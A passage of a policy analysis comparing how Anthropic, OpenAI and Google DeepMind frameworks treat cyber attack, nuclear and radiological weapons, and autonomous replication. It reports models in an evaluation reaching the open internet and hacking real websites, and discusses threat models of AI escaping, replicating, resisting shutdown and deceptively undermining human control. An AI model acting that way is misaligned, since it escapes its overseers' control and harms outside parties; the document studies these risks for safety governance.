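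Anthropic and Google had the same idea about defence, but Google set a threshold and relaxed the security it recommended, while Anthropic postponed setting one.

Anthropic's reason was a fair one for delay, since it depended on evidence that did not exist yet. But the rewritten policy of February 2026 contained no cyber threshold, no list of capabilities under study and no finding that defence had kept pace. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it discussed biological weapons at some length but not the misuse of models for cyber attack. The current version, 3.4, does not explain the omission either.

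The most useful evidence is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February. It lists the criteria that Anthropic uses to choose which threats its policy covers. Anthropic looks for:

- a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and conditions create
- scenarios that still look realistic in light of history, so that historically rare or less damaging attacks get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern
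- some additional considerations, such as whether work on one threat helps with others, and whether the threat is hard to spot early and respond to, in which case prevention matters more

Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyber attack. Anthropic says its Threat Intelligence team monitors risks outside the policy, including attackers' use of AI, so that the company can develop defences. It argues that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards than spreading its effort over many. This argument supports a short list but does not by itself settle which risks should be on it.

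Applying the criteria gives a mixed result. On damage and likelihood, Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damage, which is the size of a harm times its probability. To use invented figures, a 5% chance each year of a cyber attack costing $200 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of a new biological weapon costing $10 trillion would both have an expected damage of $10 billion a year. By this measure, likely harms of moderate size can be as serious as unlikely disasters.

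Cyber attacks can't meet the definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's policy, which concerns existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Their expected damage might therefore be high enough to qualify, yet they would still fall outside the policy because no single attack is severe enough.

History seems to be a reason to leave cyber attack out of Anthropic's policy, since even the worst attacks so far have done far less damage than the worst pandemics. But Anthropic allows an exception if there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern, and its own researchers have given some. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview shows that models are heading towards finding and exploiting security flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers.

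The best argument for Anthropic's lack of a formal cyber threshold is early warning. Cyber attackers make constant attempts, many of them small, so a company that monitors how people use its models can learn about new methods before anyone causes a disaster. With a biological weapon, the first successful attempt might be the disaster, so a policy focused on prevention is more useful there.

The case is weaker because cyber attacks can also worsen the other threats. According to Anthropic's February report, its security is not meant to keep out state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws. If AI gave hundreds of groups that ability, many more people might be able to steal Anthropic's models, and a thief could remove the safeguards that stop them from helping with biological weapons.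 Work on cyber attack would then also help with biological weapons, a threat that Anthropic does prioritize.

Anthropic's policy covers some cyber attacks, but only those in which the model is the attacker. The threats it lists include sabotage, such as a model planting flaws in the code of an organization that relies on the model, or exploiting existing flaws, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. They do not include a person using the same model to attack a power grid.

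Anthropic kept this arrangement in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the three threat models in Anthropic's second Risk Report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz called it odd, "even now", to leave cyber out of the core threats. He understood the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

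In a proposal for regulating frontier developers, Anthropic gave priority to catastrophic risks from biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. Apart from cyber operations, these correspond closely to the threats in Anthropic's own policy.

The difference may have a good explanation, since a government might reasonably ask companies to cover more risks than a company would cover voluntarily, and Anthropic says it meets legal duties through separate documents. But the proposal makes it hard to argue that Anthropic leaves out cyber attack because the risk can't be catastrophic. It seems more likely that Anthropic ranks cyber attack below its other priorities or thinks it can handle the risk better elsewhere, though it has not said which.

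### Whether cyber attack meets OpenAI's criteria

Cyber attacks could plausibly cause severe harm, since an attacker who disabled a power grid in winter or a country's payment systems could kill people or do enormous economic damage. A model's ability to carry out such attacks is also easier to measure than its ability to persuade, because testers can give it a copy of a real system and see whether it gets in.

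OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to many well-defended real-world systems, but nobody can responsibly test a model by attacking working power stations. Testers must use copies, which may lack the alert human defenders that a real attacker would face.

The tests can also cause the harm they are supposed to measure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

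NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, is often described as the most costly cyber attack on record. A widely quoted US estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. It would take twenty attacks of that size to reach $200 billion, a low reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would add together the damage from separate attacks in the same year.

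This is a problem for the High threshold in particular, because OpenAI's main worry there is more attacks of the kinds that already happen. Either OpenAI adds up the losses from many separate attacks, or it has in mind a single attack far worse than any so far. The Critical threshold fits the severity criterion more easily, because a model that could break into many critical systems at once might cause all the damage in one event.

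NotPetya also complicates the **net new** criterion. Western governments blamed Russia's military for the attack, which happened four years before OpenAI's suggested baseline of 2021. A capable state does not need frontier AI to cause great damage with malware. If OpenAI looked only at the type of harm, cyber attack would not count as new.

OpenAI also considers the scale, the cost and the kind of person responsible, and the case is much stronger on those criteria. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and every one fitted an existing category. But the catalogue doesn't cover what set the most dangerous attackers apart, which was their use of AI to run a whole sequence of steps, changing course as it went and acting without human intervention.

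So the labour was new but used existing methods. If cheaper skilled labour makes cyber attack a net new risk, it should do the same for persuasion.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, measures what attackers gain from AI in speed, scale and depth. Anthropic accepts that mass production of new exploits is a danger, but considers the risk more pronounced across the whole course of an attack, where AI lets people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. This is close to the danger described in OpenAI's High threshold, and less like its Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws.

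These cases show that AI makes attacks cheaper, but not that it has enabled severe attacks by people who could not have managed one in 2021, which is what the criterion depends on. The evidence is better for the Critical threshold, because very few people could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems in 2021, and a model that did so without help would not need those people.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Whether a cyber attack meets this criterion depends on the attack. OpenAI requires only one of the two conditions, so an attack that shuts down hospitals and power stations in a single night would qualify because people feel the harm at once, even if engineers can restore the systems within weeks.

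A gradual increase in ordinary attacks is more like the slow investment fraud discussed earlier. If criminals used a model to steal from or disable a few more companies every day, those companies would have time to repair their software and keep better backups. Yet this slow harm fairly describes what OpenAI says it fears at the High level.

Google's argument about automated defence weakens the slow case further, and OpenAI's promise to contribute to cyberdefence suggests that it also expects defenders to improve.

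OpenAI could answer that a model capable of the slow version would also make a sudden attack more likely, and that it can't wait for society to adapt when its own controls are in danger. A model that escaped monitoring might do something irreversible before anyone noticed. This is a good answer, but it relies on judging cyber attack by its worst realistic scenario, and OpenAI does not appear to have judged persuasion the same way. A sudden bank run driven by AI could meet this criterion as easily as a sudden blackout.

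Cyber attack and persuasion differ mostly in the evidence that they can cause severe harm. A cyber attack can spread automatically between machines, without each victim having to make a decision. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage this way in a short time. Nobody has shown that an AI persuasion campaign can do anything comparable. OpenAI can therefore defend including cyber attack in its Tracked Categories and leaving persuasion out, but this defence depends on how well people understand the path to severe harm, and hardly at all on whether the risk is net new or the harm can be remedied.

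### What changes when a developer restricts a model anyway

Anthropic can hold back a dangerous model without a cyber threshold, and it has been willing to hold back strong models. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as having no current plans to release it externally. In the same month OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its cyber threshold, which would have looked much the same to a waiting customer.

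Outsiders can learn more from OpenAI, which named the risk and the level it was worried about. Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons for Anthropic to keep Model 2 internal. Anthropic might have specialized it for internal work, considered it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. Nothing links the decision to cyber attack, and if Anthropic released an equally capable model next year, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed its standard.

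A missing threshold also weakens several checks that Anthropic has built into its policy:

- About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can't find that it ignored a cyber threshold it never set.
- Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Releasing a model that was dangerously good at cyber attack would not obviously be a breach.
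- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it. The promise covers only the risks Anthropic prioritizes, so it need not apply if OpenAI or Google finds a better way to prevent cyber misuse.

Restricting release also does not prevent harm that happens before release. The three hacking incidents took place in Anthropic's own testing and involved no customers. OpenAI's High threshold at least links cyber ability to safeguards for large-scale internal use. Anthropic's policy addresses internal danger through its threshold for misaligned models, which requires the company to report on monitoring and risk. But that threshold covers sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe, and it may not cover a model that gets out of a badly configured test and attacks a website.

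Holding back the strongest model also doesn't address the risk from the other models. The misuse cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic can use threat intelligence to catch people who misuse them and to help improve the safeguards, but a threshold would require it to decide before release whether a model was good enough at cyber attack to need stronger protection.

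Written thresholds may matter less than they appear to. OpenAI has a Critical threshold, yet it released a model it rated Critical. Mowshowitz no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a leading developer to find a way around a threshold when a model seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed one when it is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release and when.

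A flexible approach is especially appealing for cyber attack because the people who protect hospitals and banks need strong models too. A rule that withheld a model from everyone could leave them at a disadvantage to attackers who have a model from elsewhere. Anthropic was already considering tiered access in 2025 for this reason or a similar one.

But a developer can set a threshold and still give some users access to models that cross it. OpenAI's framework accepts trusted access as a safeguard, and Google takes the size and audience of a release into account. Anthropic could set a cyber threshold whose main requirement was tiered access, and still give defenders its best models. Mowshowitz has doubts about the documents, but he wants developers to honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter, because they will be under pressure to find excuses whenever a release is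 close.

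## Nuclear and radiological weapons: merged with biological risk, demoted or dropped

For ten weeks in early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had thresholds for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. On 4 February, Google DeepMind widened its biological threshold to cover all four. On 15 April, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list. Ten months later Anthropic took them out of its policy, which left Google DeepMind as the only one of the three with a threshold for them.

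The developers could disagree about whether the harm from persuasion, and to some extent from cyber attack, would be severe enough. Nobody doubts that a nuclear weapon could cause severe harm, but it is harder to say how much AI adds to that danger and whether a private company can find out.

### How the coverage changed

OpenAI's research list covers a model that could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one much faster "while remaining undetected". The condition about detection makes sense because governments rely on inspections and export controls to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and can try to stop a programme they notice early.

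OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards if the nuclear risk grows, whereas it would move autonomous replication to the Tracked Categories if that risk grew. It therefore seems to expect nuclear weapons to stay on the research list even if its models become more dangerous.

A model reaches Google's CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google does not publish the scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them involves a nuclear or radiological weapon. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for the same group of people, covering significant but not severe harm. Google gives no reason for the addition in its change log.

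In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary, reproduces the wording, which Anthropic was still using in May 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, kept much of this wording but named only chemical and biological weapons.

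| Who receives the help | Weapons covered in May 2025 (2.2) | Weapons covered in February 2026 (3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| People with a basic technical background | Any CBRN weapon | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Better-resourced teams | Any CBRN weapon, if the model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |

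Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length without mentioning that it had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. The closest it came to giving a reason was describing the stricter release safeguards it had used since May 2025 as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons".

Anthropic may therefore have changed the text to match what it already did. Some of the wording in version 2.2 supports this. Anthropic called its higher threshold "CBRN-4" but defined it as helping a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to approximate a world-class bioweapons team, so no nuclear programme could meet the definition.

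The test for the lower threshold suited biology much better than nuclear weapons, although the threshold named all four kinds of weapon and Anthropic kept a confidential list of specific CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic asked what attackers could achieve with a model if they had funding, no specialized expertise and up to a year. Hardly anyone could build a nuclear weapon under those conditions, whatever advice they had, because they could not get the material. The change probably made more difference to radiological weapons, which an attacker might build within a year.

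The entry on automated research in Anthropic's current policy mentions weapons development, which could in principle include nuclear weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats, published in the same month as version 3.0, offer another possible explanation. They favour threats in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies. Nuclear weapons score very highly on potential damage, but Anthropic could argue that access to nuclear material matters more than access to a model. It does not make this argument in its policy or announcement, so readers cannot assess the reasons for its decision as they can OpenAI's.

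### OpenAI's reasons for the research list

OpenAI gives its reasons in one paragraph:

- Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but making a working weapon takes a great deal of further knowledge and expertise, which is classified.
- There are significant physical barriers, including access to fissile material (the material that sustains a nuclear explosion) and specialized equipment.
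- Because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

The secrecy of the knowledge supports OpenAI's decision less than it seems to. Public training text is unlikely to include classified documents, but a model might be able to derive some of the missing steps from published science. If lack of expertise stops people from building a weapon, a safety framework is supposed to catch a model that could supply it. Anthropic now defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as the point where a model can replace scarce human specialists.

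The physical barriers are a much better reason. OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires a path to severe harm that frontier AI *enables*, and even a group with perfect instructions can't build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. A biological attacker needs materials too, but governments guard fissile material far more closely than most laboratory supplies. A model might help someone steal or smuggle fissile material, but it would have to help them get past armed guards and intelligence agencies.

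This reason applies mainly to terrorist groups, because a government with enough time and money can produce its own material. It might gain more from a model that solved engineering problems or helped it hide purchases. OpenAI's definition would cover such help, since it includes speeding up the development of a nuclear threat.

The difficulty of testing is the reason that best fits OpenAI's criteria. A company can't check whether a model's answer to a nuclear question is dangerous if it isn't allowed to know the right answer. Nuclear weapons would then clearly meet the severity criterion but fail the measurability one, which makes the research list a natural place for them. The evidence suggests the opposite about persuasion, that it meets the measurability criterion but not the severity one.

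But OpenAI wrote only that nuclear weapons development cannot be *fully* studied outside a classified context, and it accepts incomplete tests for biological weapons. It can also use tests made by others, and the US government has people who know the right answers.

In late January 2025, less than three months before it moved nuclear weapons to the research list, OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would get access to its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the work included a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearance would review some uses and advise on AI safety.

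That agreement covered government scientists' use of OpenAI's models, not tests of whether the models could help someone build a bomb. Still, it shows that OpenAI had some staff who could work in a classified setting. OpenAI also promised in the framework to consult US national security experts on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks, so it may have considered the place of those risks on the research list temporary.

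### Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration

By then, Anthropic had found a way to have its models tested without learning any secrets. In April 2024, it began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of them.

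The partners then built a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmful and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. They did this in several steps:

1. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents.
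2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could check conversations as they happened.
3. Anthropic generated artificial conversations to test the classifier, because it could not hand over its users' private ones. It used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process.

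In the preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only about 80 benign prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all 300 prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the set must have been harmful. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would still have roughly a 9% chance of getting all 80 right.

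A 3% false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has a harmless reason. If one such conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct one. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that AI companies generally struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

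The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

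These figures show how well Anthropic's classifier can spot someone asking about nuclear weapons, but not how much Claude could help that person. The NNSA's year of red-teaming was more relevant to that question, but Anthropic's announcement gives no results from it. The announcement also doesn't mention radiological weapons, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

The partnership weakens OpenAI's argument about testing, because a company doesn't need to study nuclear weapons in a classified setting if the government can do so and report back what it is allowed to share. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA.

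OpenAI could reply that the partnership shows how difficult such testing is. The NNSA needed a year before the partners started building safeguards, while OpenAI wants tests it can run before every major release. A company that relies on the government for its results may also be unable to publish them, or even see them in full. OpenAI could still track nuclear weapons risk under those limits, but outsiders could not check its rating.

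A government can also withdraw its help for reasons unrelated to the tests. Within days of Anthropic's version 3.0, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March (Fortune, 2026).

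Anthropic's new policy, which dropped nuclear weapons, took effect before Trump's order, so the loss of its testing partner does not appear to be the reason for the change. The dispute may have been building for some time, but Anthropic has not connected it with the policy.

An order Trump signed in June 2026 may offer another route to government testing. It asks developers to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted Astra for this review. The standards are confidential, and neither side has to publish the results. If the reviewers test for nuclear risks, that would remove much of OpenAI's difficulty, but the public can't tell whether they do.

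### Radiological weapons and the Goiânia accident

OpenAI's reasons are almost entirely about nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material to contaminate people and places, without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories around the world use such material, and much of the basic science is public. OpenAI's points about secrecy and fissile material therefore do little to explain why radiological weapons are on the research list.

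OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks "related but distinct". It prioritizes nuclear research because it believes nuclear weapons could do much more harm, and it expects some of that research to apply to radiological weapons too. It does not say which of its criteria radiological weapons fail.

An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives some idea of the scale of harm. In September 1987, two men took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and sold it for scrap. The part contained radioactive caesium, a powder that glowed blue in the dark, and people passed the powder around among family and friends before anyone realized what it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that four people had died and 249 had been contaminated. The authorities checked about 112,000 people for radiation and demolished several houses.

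The table compares the accident with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. There is no agreed figure for the accident's total cost, so the table uses a deliberately high estimate of $1 billion.

| | Goiânia | OpenAI's line, on a low reading | Goiânia as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and grave injuries | 4 deaths among about 20 people who needed hospital treatment | 2,000 people | About 1% |
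| Economic damage | $1 billion at most | $200 billion | 0.5% |

Even if all 249 contaminated people had been gravely injured, the total would have been only about an eighth of the 2,000. The other effects of contamination, such as fear and the loss of homes, would count only through their economic cost.

A deliberate attack could be much worse, especially in the business district of a large city, but it would probably have to reach OpenAI's threshold through economic damage. It might do so by closing a district for two years, if that district produced $100 billion a year and none of its businesses could work elsewhere. In practice, many of them would move, and the authorities would reopen the district in stages.

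The accident also bears on whether the risk is net new. People with no expert knowledge contaminated hundreds of people by mistake, so an attacker who wanted to do something similar in 2021 did not need frontier AI. A model might help someone cause far more damage, but OpenAI would need evidence that a lack of advice had prevented earlier attacks, rather than a lack of material or of desire to try.

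On this evidence, OpenAI was right by its own criteria to stop tracking radiological weapons, but for reasons it did not give. The risk they pose is probably not severe enough to qualify, and it may not be net new. More research on testing would not change that, so it is less clear what OpenAI would have to learn before it moved them off the research list.

Harm on the scale of Goiânia seems to fit Google's lower threshold. Four deaths and a frightened city are surely significant, but not severe by any of the three developers' standards. This is a guess, because Google gives no figure for either threshold. Google would also have to find that the model had given real help.

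Google's lower threshold lets its framework formally cover a weapon that is dangerous but unlikely to kill thousands. OpenAI has no equivalent, because a risk must be capable of reaching its severe-harm threshold to become a Tracked Category. Its models' refusals still offer some protection, but OpenAI has no written capability level at which it must strengthen those safeguards for such weapons.

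### Whether a CBRN label means nuclear testing

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, show how much one label can conceal. Three examples from 2025 all had CBRN sections, but the developers had tested nuclear risk in quite different ways:

- In January 2025, while it still tracked all four kinds of weapon together, OpenAI published a system card for its o3-mini model. It had asked the model questions about nuclear engineering and about the development of nuclear and radiological weapons, and concluded that o3-mini could not meaningfully help with them. OpenAI warned that it had used only unclassified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.
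- In its system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic explained that it did not run its own nuclear and radiological tests. It left them to the NNSA and did not publish the results.
- Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes experts judging the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The multiple-choice tests were about biology and chemistry.

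So the label meant some unclassified testing at OpenAI, secret government testing at Anthropic, and a partly separate set of questions at Google. Readers can't learn from any of these how much a model could help a skilled team with the classified parts of the work.

OpenAI's o3-mini card also helps to explain the decision the company made three months later. In the card, OpenAI showed that it could run nuclear tests and identified classified information as their main limitation, so the reason it later gave for the change was not new. But it could have kept running the unclassified tests as an early warning, since a model that failed basic questions in nuclear engineering would be unlikely to help with harder ones.

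These examples may not describe the tests on newer models. Under their current rules, OpenAI can leave nuclear tests out of a system card, and Anthropic can leave nuclear weapons out of its Risk Reports. Google must assess its models against a CBRN threshold, but it has not promised to report separate results for each kind of weapon.

A reader who sees that a new model is below a CBRN threshold should therefore look for a result specific to nuclear or radiological weapons, and check who ran the test. Without such a result, the rating may be based mostly on biology, which is reasonable for judging biological risk. But a model's skill at solving laboratory problems is very weak evidence of how much it knows about nuclear engineering.

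### Whether to merge, separate or demote these risks

If a developer treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a single domain, the same safeguards can block requests about all four, and the same team can investigate suspicious users. Someone who wants to hurt a lot of people may not care which weapon they use, and might ask a model which would be easiest. If the developer covered only some of the weapons, the model could refuse to discuss those and still help with another.

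Merging works less well for thresholds and security. Google's single security level for CBRN partly assumes that the people who would benefit most from a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That may be true of a small group interested in biological weapons, but it is much less true of a government that wants a nuclear weapon, because such a government may have skilled hackers and would have a strong motive to steal the model.

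Google's threshold may not cover that government anyway, though Google doesn't define "low to medium" resources and a poor state might count as medium. The threshold most clearly covers people for whom fissile material is the greatest obstacle, so although Google includes nuclear weapons in its framework, its wording largely covers the least plausible nuclear attackers.

A developer that set a separate threshold for each kind of weapon could say who it was worried about in each case. A radiological threshold could cover small groups and significant harm, while a nuclear one could cover states and severe harm. The developer would also have to report a result for each kind of weapon, so it could not use biological tests as a substitute for the others.

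The main drawback of a separate nuclear threshold is that a developer would need outside help from people with access to classified information to tell whether a model had reached it. If the government refused or withdrew that help, the developer would have to hold back models that were probably harmless or release them without knowing whether they had reached the threshold. The developer could reduce this problem by using unclassified tests to rule out weaker models and asking the government to examine only the strongest.

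OpenAI's demotion of nuclear risk at least makes clear that the company can't measure that risk properly. A developer that kept a nuclear threshold without a good test might give a false impression of safety. Demotion also leaves more time for work on biological risk, where attackers face fewer physical barriers and companies have already seen worrying behaviour. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

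That is a good argument for putting biology first, but it does not show that nuclear weapons need no threshold. OpenAI's case for demoting them was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. Since then, Anthropic has described how a private company and the NNSA can work together without sharing secrets, and the US government has begun reviewing frontier models before release. If OpenAI can get nuclear results from the government, it should either make nuclear weapons a Tracked Category or explain which other criterion they fail. The obvious explanation would be the physical barriers, but OpenAI would have to show why these protect against governments as well as terrorists.

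The largest gap in the current frameworks is in how they cover help for state programmes. Anthropic has dropped its reference to moderately resourced states, so none of the three developers now has a threshold that clearly applies to a model helping a government build its first nuclear weapon.

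## Autonomous replication: how all three developers replaced it with other risks

Autonomous replication is the danger that a model escapes by copying itself to new machines, obtains the money or computing power to stay there, and keeps running without human help. A company should be able to find out for itself whether its model could do this, because it owns the model, the computers and most of the security involved. By contrast, assessing whether the model could advance a nuclear programme requires the government's help.

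OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a threshold for autonomous replication in their first frameworks. None has a separate threshold for it now, and only OpenAI still lists the risk by name.

### The first thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical for autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, copy itself out past the security measures of the time, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it still rated Critical with safeguards in place.

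The levels below Critical measured different abilities. A model that could rent a cloud server or complete a paid job on a freelance site was rated Medium, and OpenAI allowed itself to release models at that level. The High level covered machine learning work on OpenAI's own code and did not mention survival or copying. A model could therefore get steadily better at sustaining itself without any change in its rating until it could replicate. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought at the time that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, since a mistake there could be fatal, and so did the High threshold for autonomy.

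Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a single autonomy threshold. A model reached it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google worried that such a model could do harm in many ways and that a shortage of money or computers would not limit it. Google classed this risk as misuse, so it was thinking mainly of people who would start the model running and perhaps support it. If a model came close to the threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would pause the model's release or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

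Anthropic set its threshold in September 2023, and reaching it automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic later explained in its record of changes that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

The three companies agreed that replication was dangerous but set different thresholds for it. OpenAI put it at the top of its scale, while Anthropic used it to trigger the next set of safeguards.

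### What the developers put in its place

| Developer | Closest thresholds or categories now | A replicating model they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (tracked); long-range autonomy and replication (research list) | One that is below High in every Tracked Category |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness; AI research | One that a criminal runs openly, with no need to hide from anyone at Google |
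| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | One that escapes before anyone relies on it for important work |

**Anthropic** changed first and gave the clearest reason. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but did not by itself trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not need the stricter standard. That is a good reason to raise the threshold but a weaker one for removing it, and the current policy has neither the threshold nor the checkpoint.

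The same update added a threshold for AI research, because rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess new risks. In version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles its earlier rate, probably because of automation, and looks likely to speed up further.

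The threshold for misaligned systems is closer to the old concern, but it applies only when people rely heavily on a model and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The model must also be good enough at working alone and at subterfuge to make sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge them.

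This supports a decent argument for the change, although Anthropic doesn't make it in the policy. A model with aims of its own may have more influence if it stays inside the company, which pays to run it and asks it to help build the next model. If it escaped, it would have to find money and computers while people hunted for it.

In 2024, **Google DeepMind** listed misaligned AI as a possible addition to its framework. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added misalignment and removed autonomy. The new version had two levels for deceptive alignment, which Google defined as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. The first had almost the same wording as today's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model would reach the second if Google could not rule out that it might significantly undermine human control even while Google monitored its outputs, including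 its written reasoning. Google took no position on how likely any of this was.

In September 2025 Google kept both levels but called them illustrative. In April 2026 it turned the first into a Tracked Capability Level and merged it with AI research. It dropped the second, which had covered the harder case of a model that monitoring can't catch. Google mentions the merger in its change log but not the removal of the second level.

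Google lowered the first level's status but made its requirements stricter. It used to be a Critical level, the kind Google reserves for severe harm, and had no rule for when the risk was acceptable. It is now a Tracked level, which stands for lesser harm, but Google must judge the risk acceptable before release. Google can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

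Moving from autonomy to misalignment also changed who Google was worried about. A gang could rent servers and set a model to work on scams, with instructions to buy more servers and start more copies as the money comes in. The model wouldn't need to deceive anyone at Google or understand much about its own situation, because the gang would want it to spread. The 2024 threshold described such a model quite well, but the 2026 one may not apply to it. Google still mentions the risk of a model escaping, noting that security for models at its AI research thresholds also protects against a model "exfiltrating itself".

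**OpenAI** split up its model autonomy category in April 2025 and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category. It thought the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication were not yet mature enough for the same scrutiny, though these risks might qualify later.

OpenAI treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as separate research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyber attack, without a person directing it. For this category, OpenAI calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. It has no such requirement for replication.

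Replication can still come up in that report. OpenAI may argue, for example, that a misaligned model is safe because it has no means to "persist sufficiently to execute the harm". It would then need evidence of how well the model can keep itself running outside its intended environment, which is much of what a replication test measures.

### Why OpenAI's definition is so hard to meet

OpenAI calls the research category Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Under its definition, a model must be able to:

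- survive, replicate and resist shutdown
- acquire the resources to maintain and expand its operations
- commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, on instruction or on its own initiative
- do all this without also using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in another category

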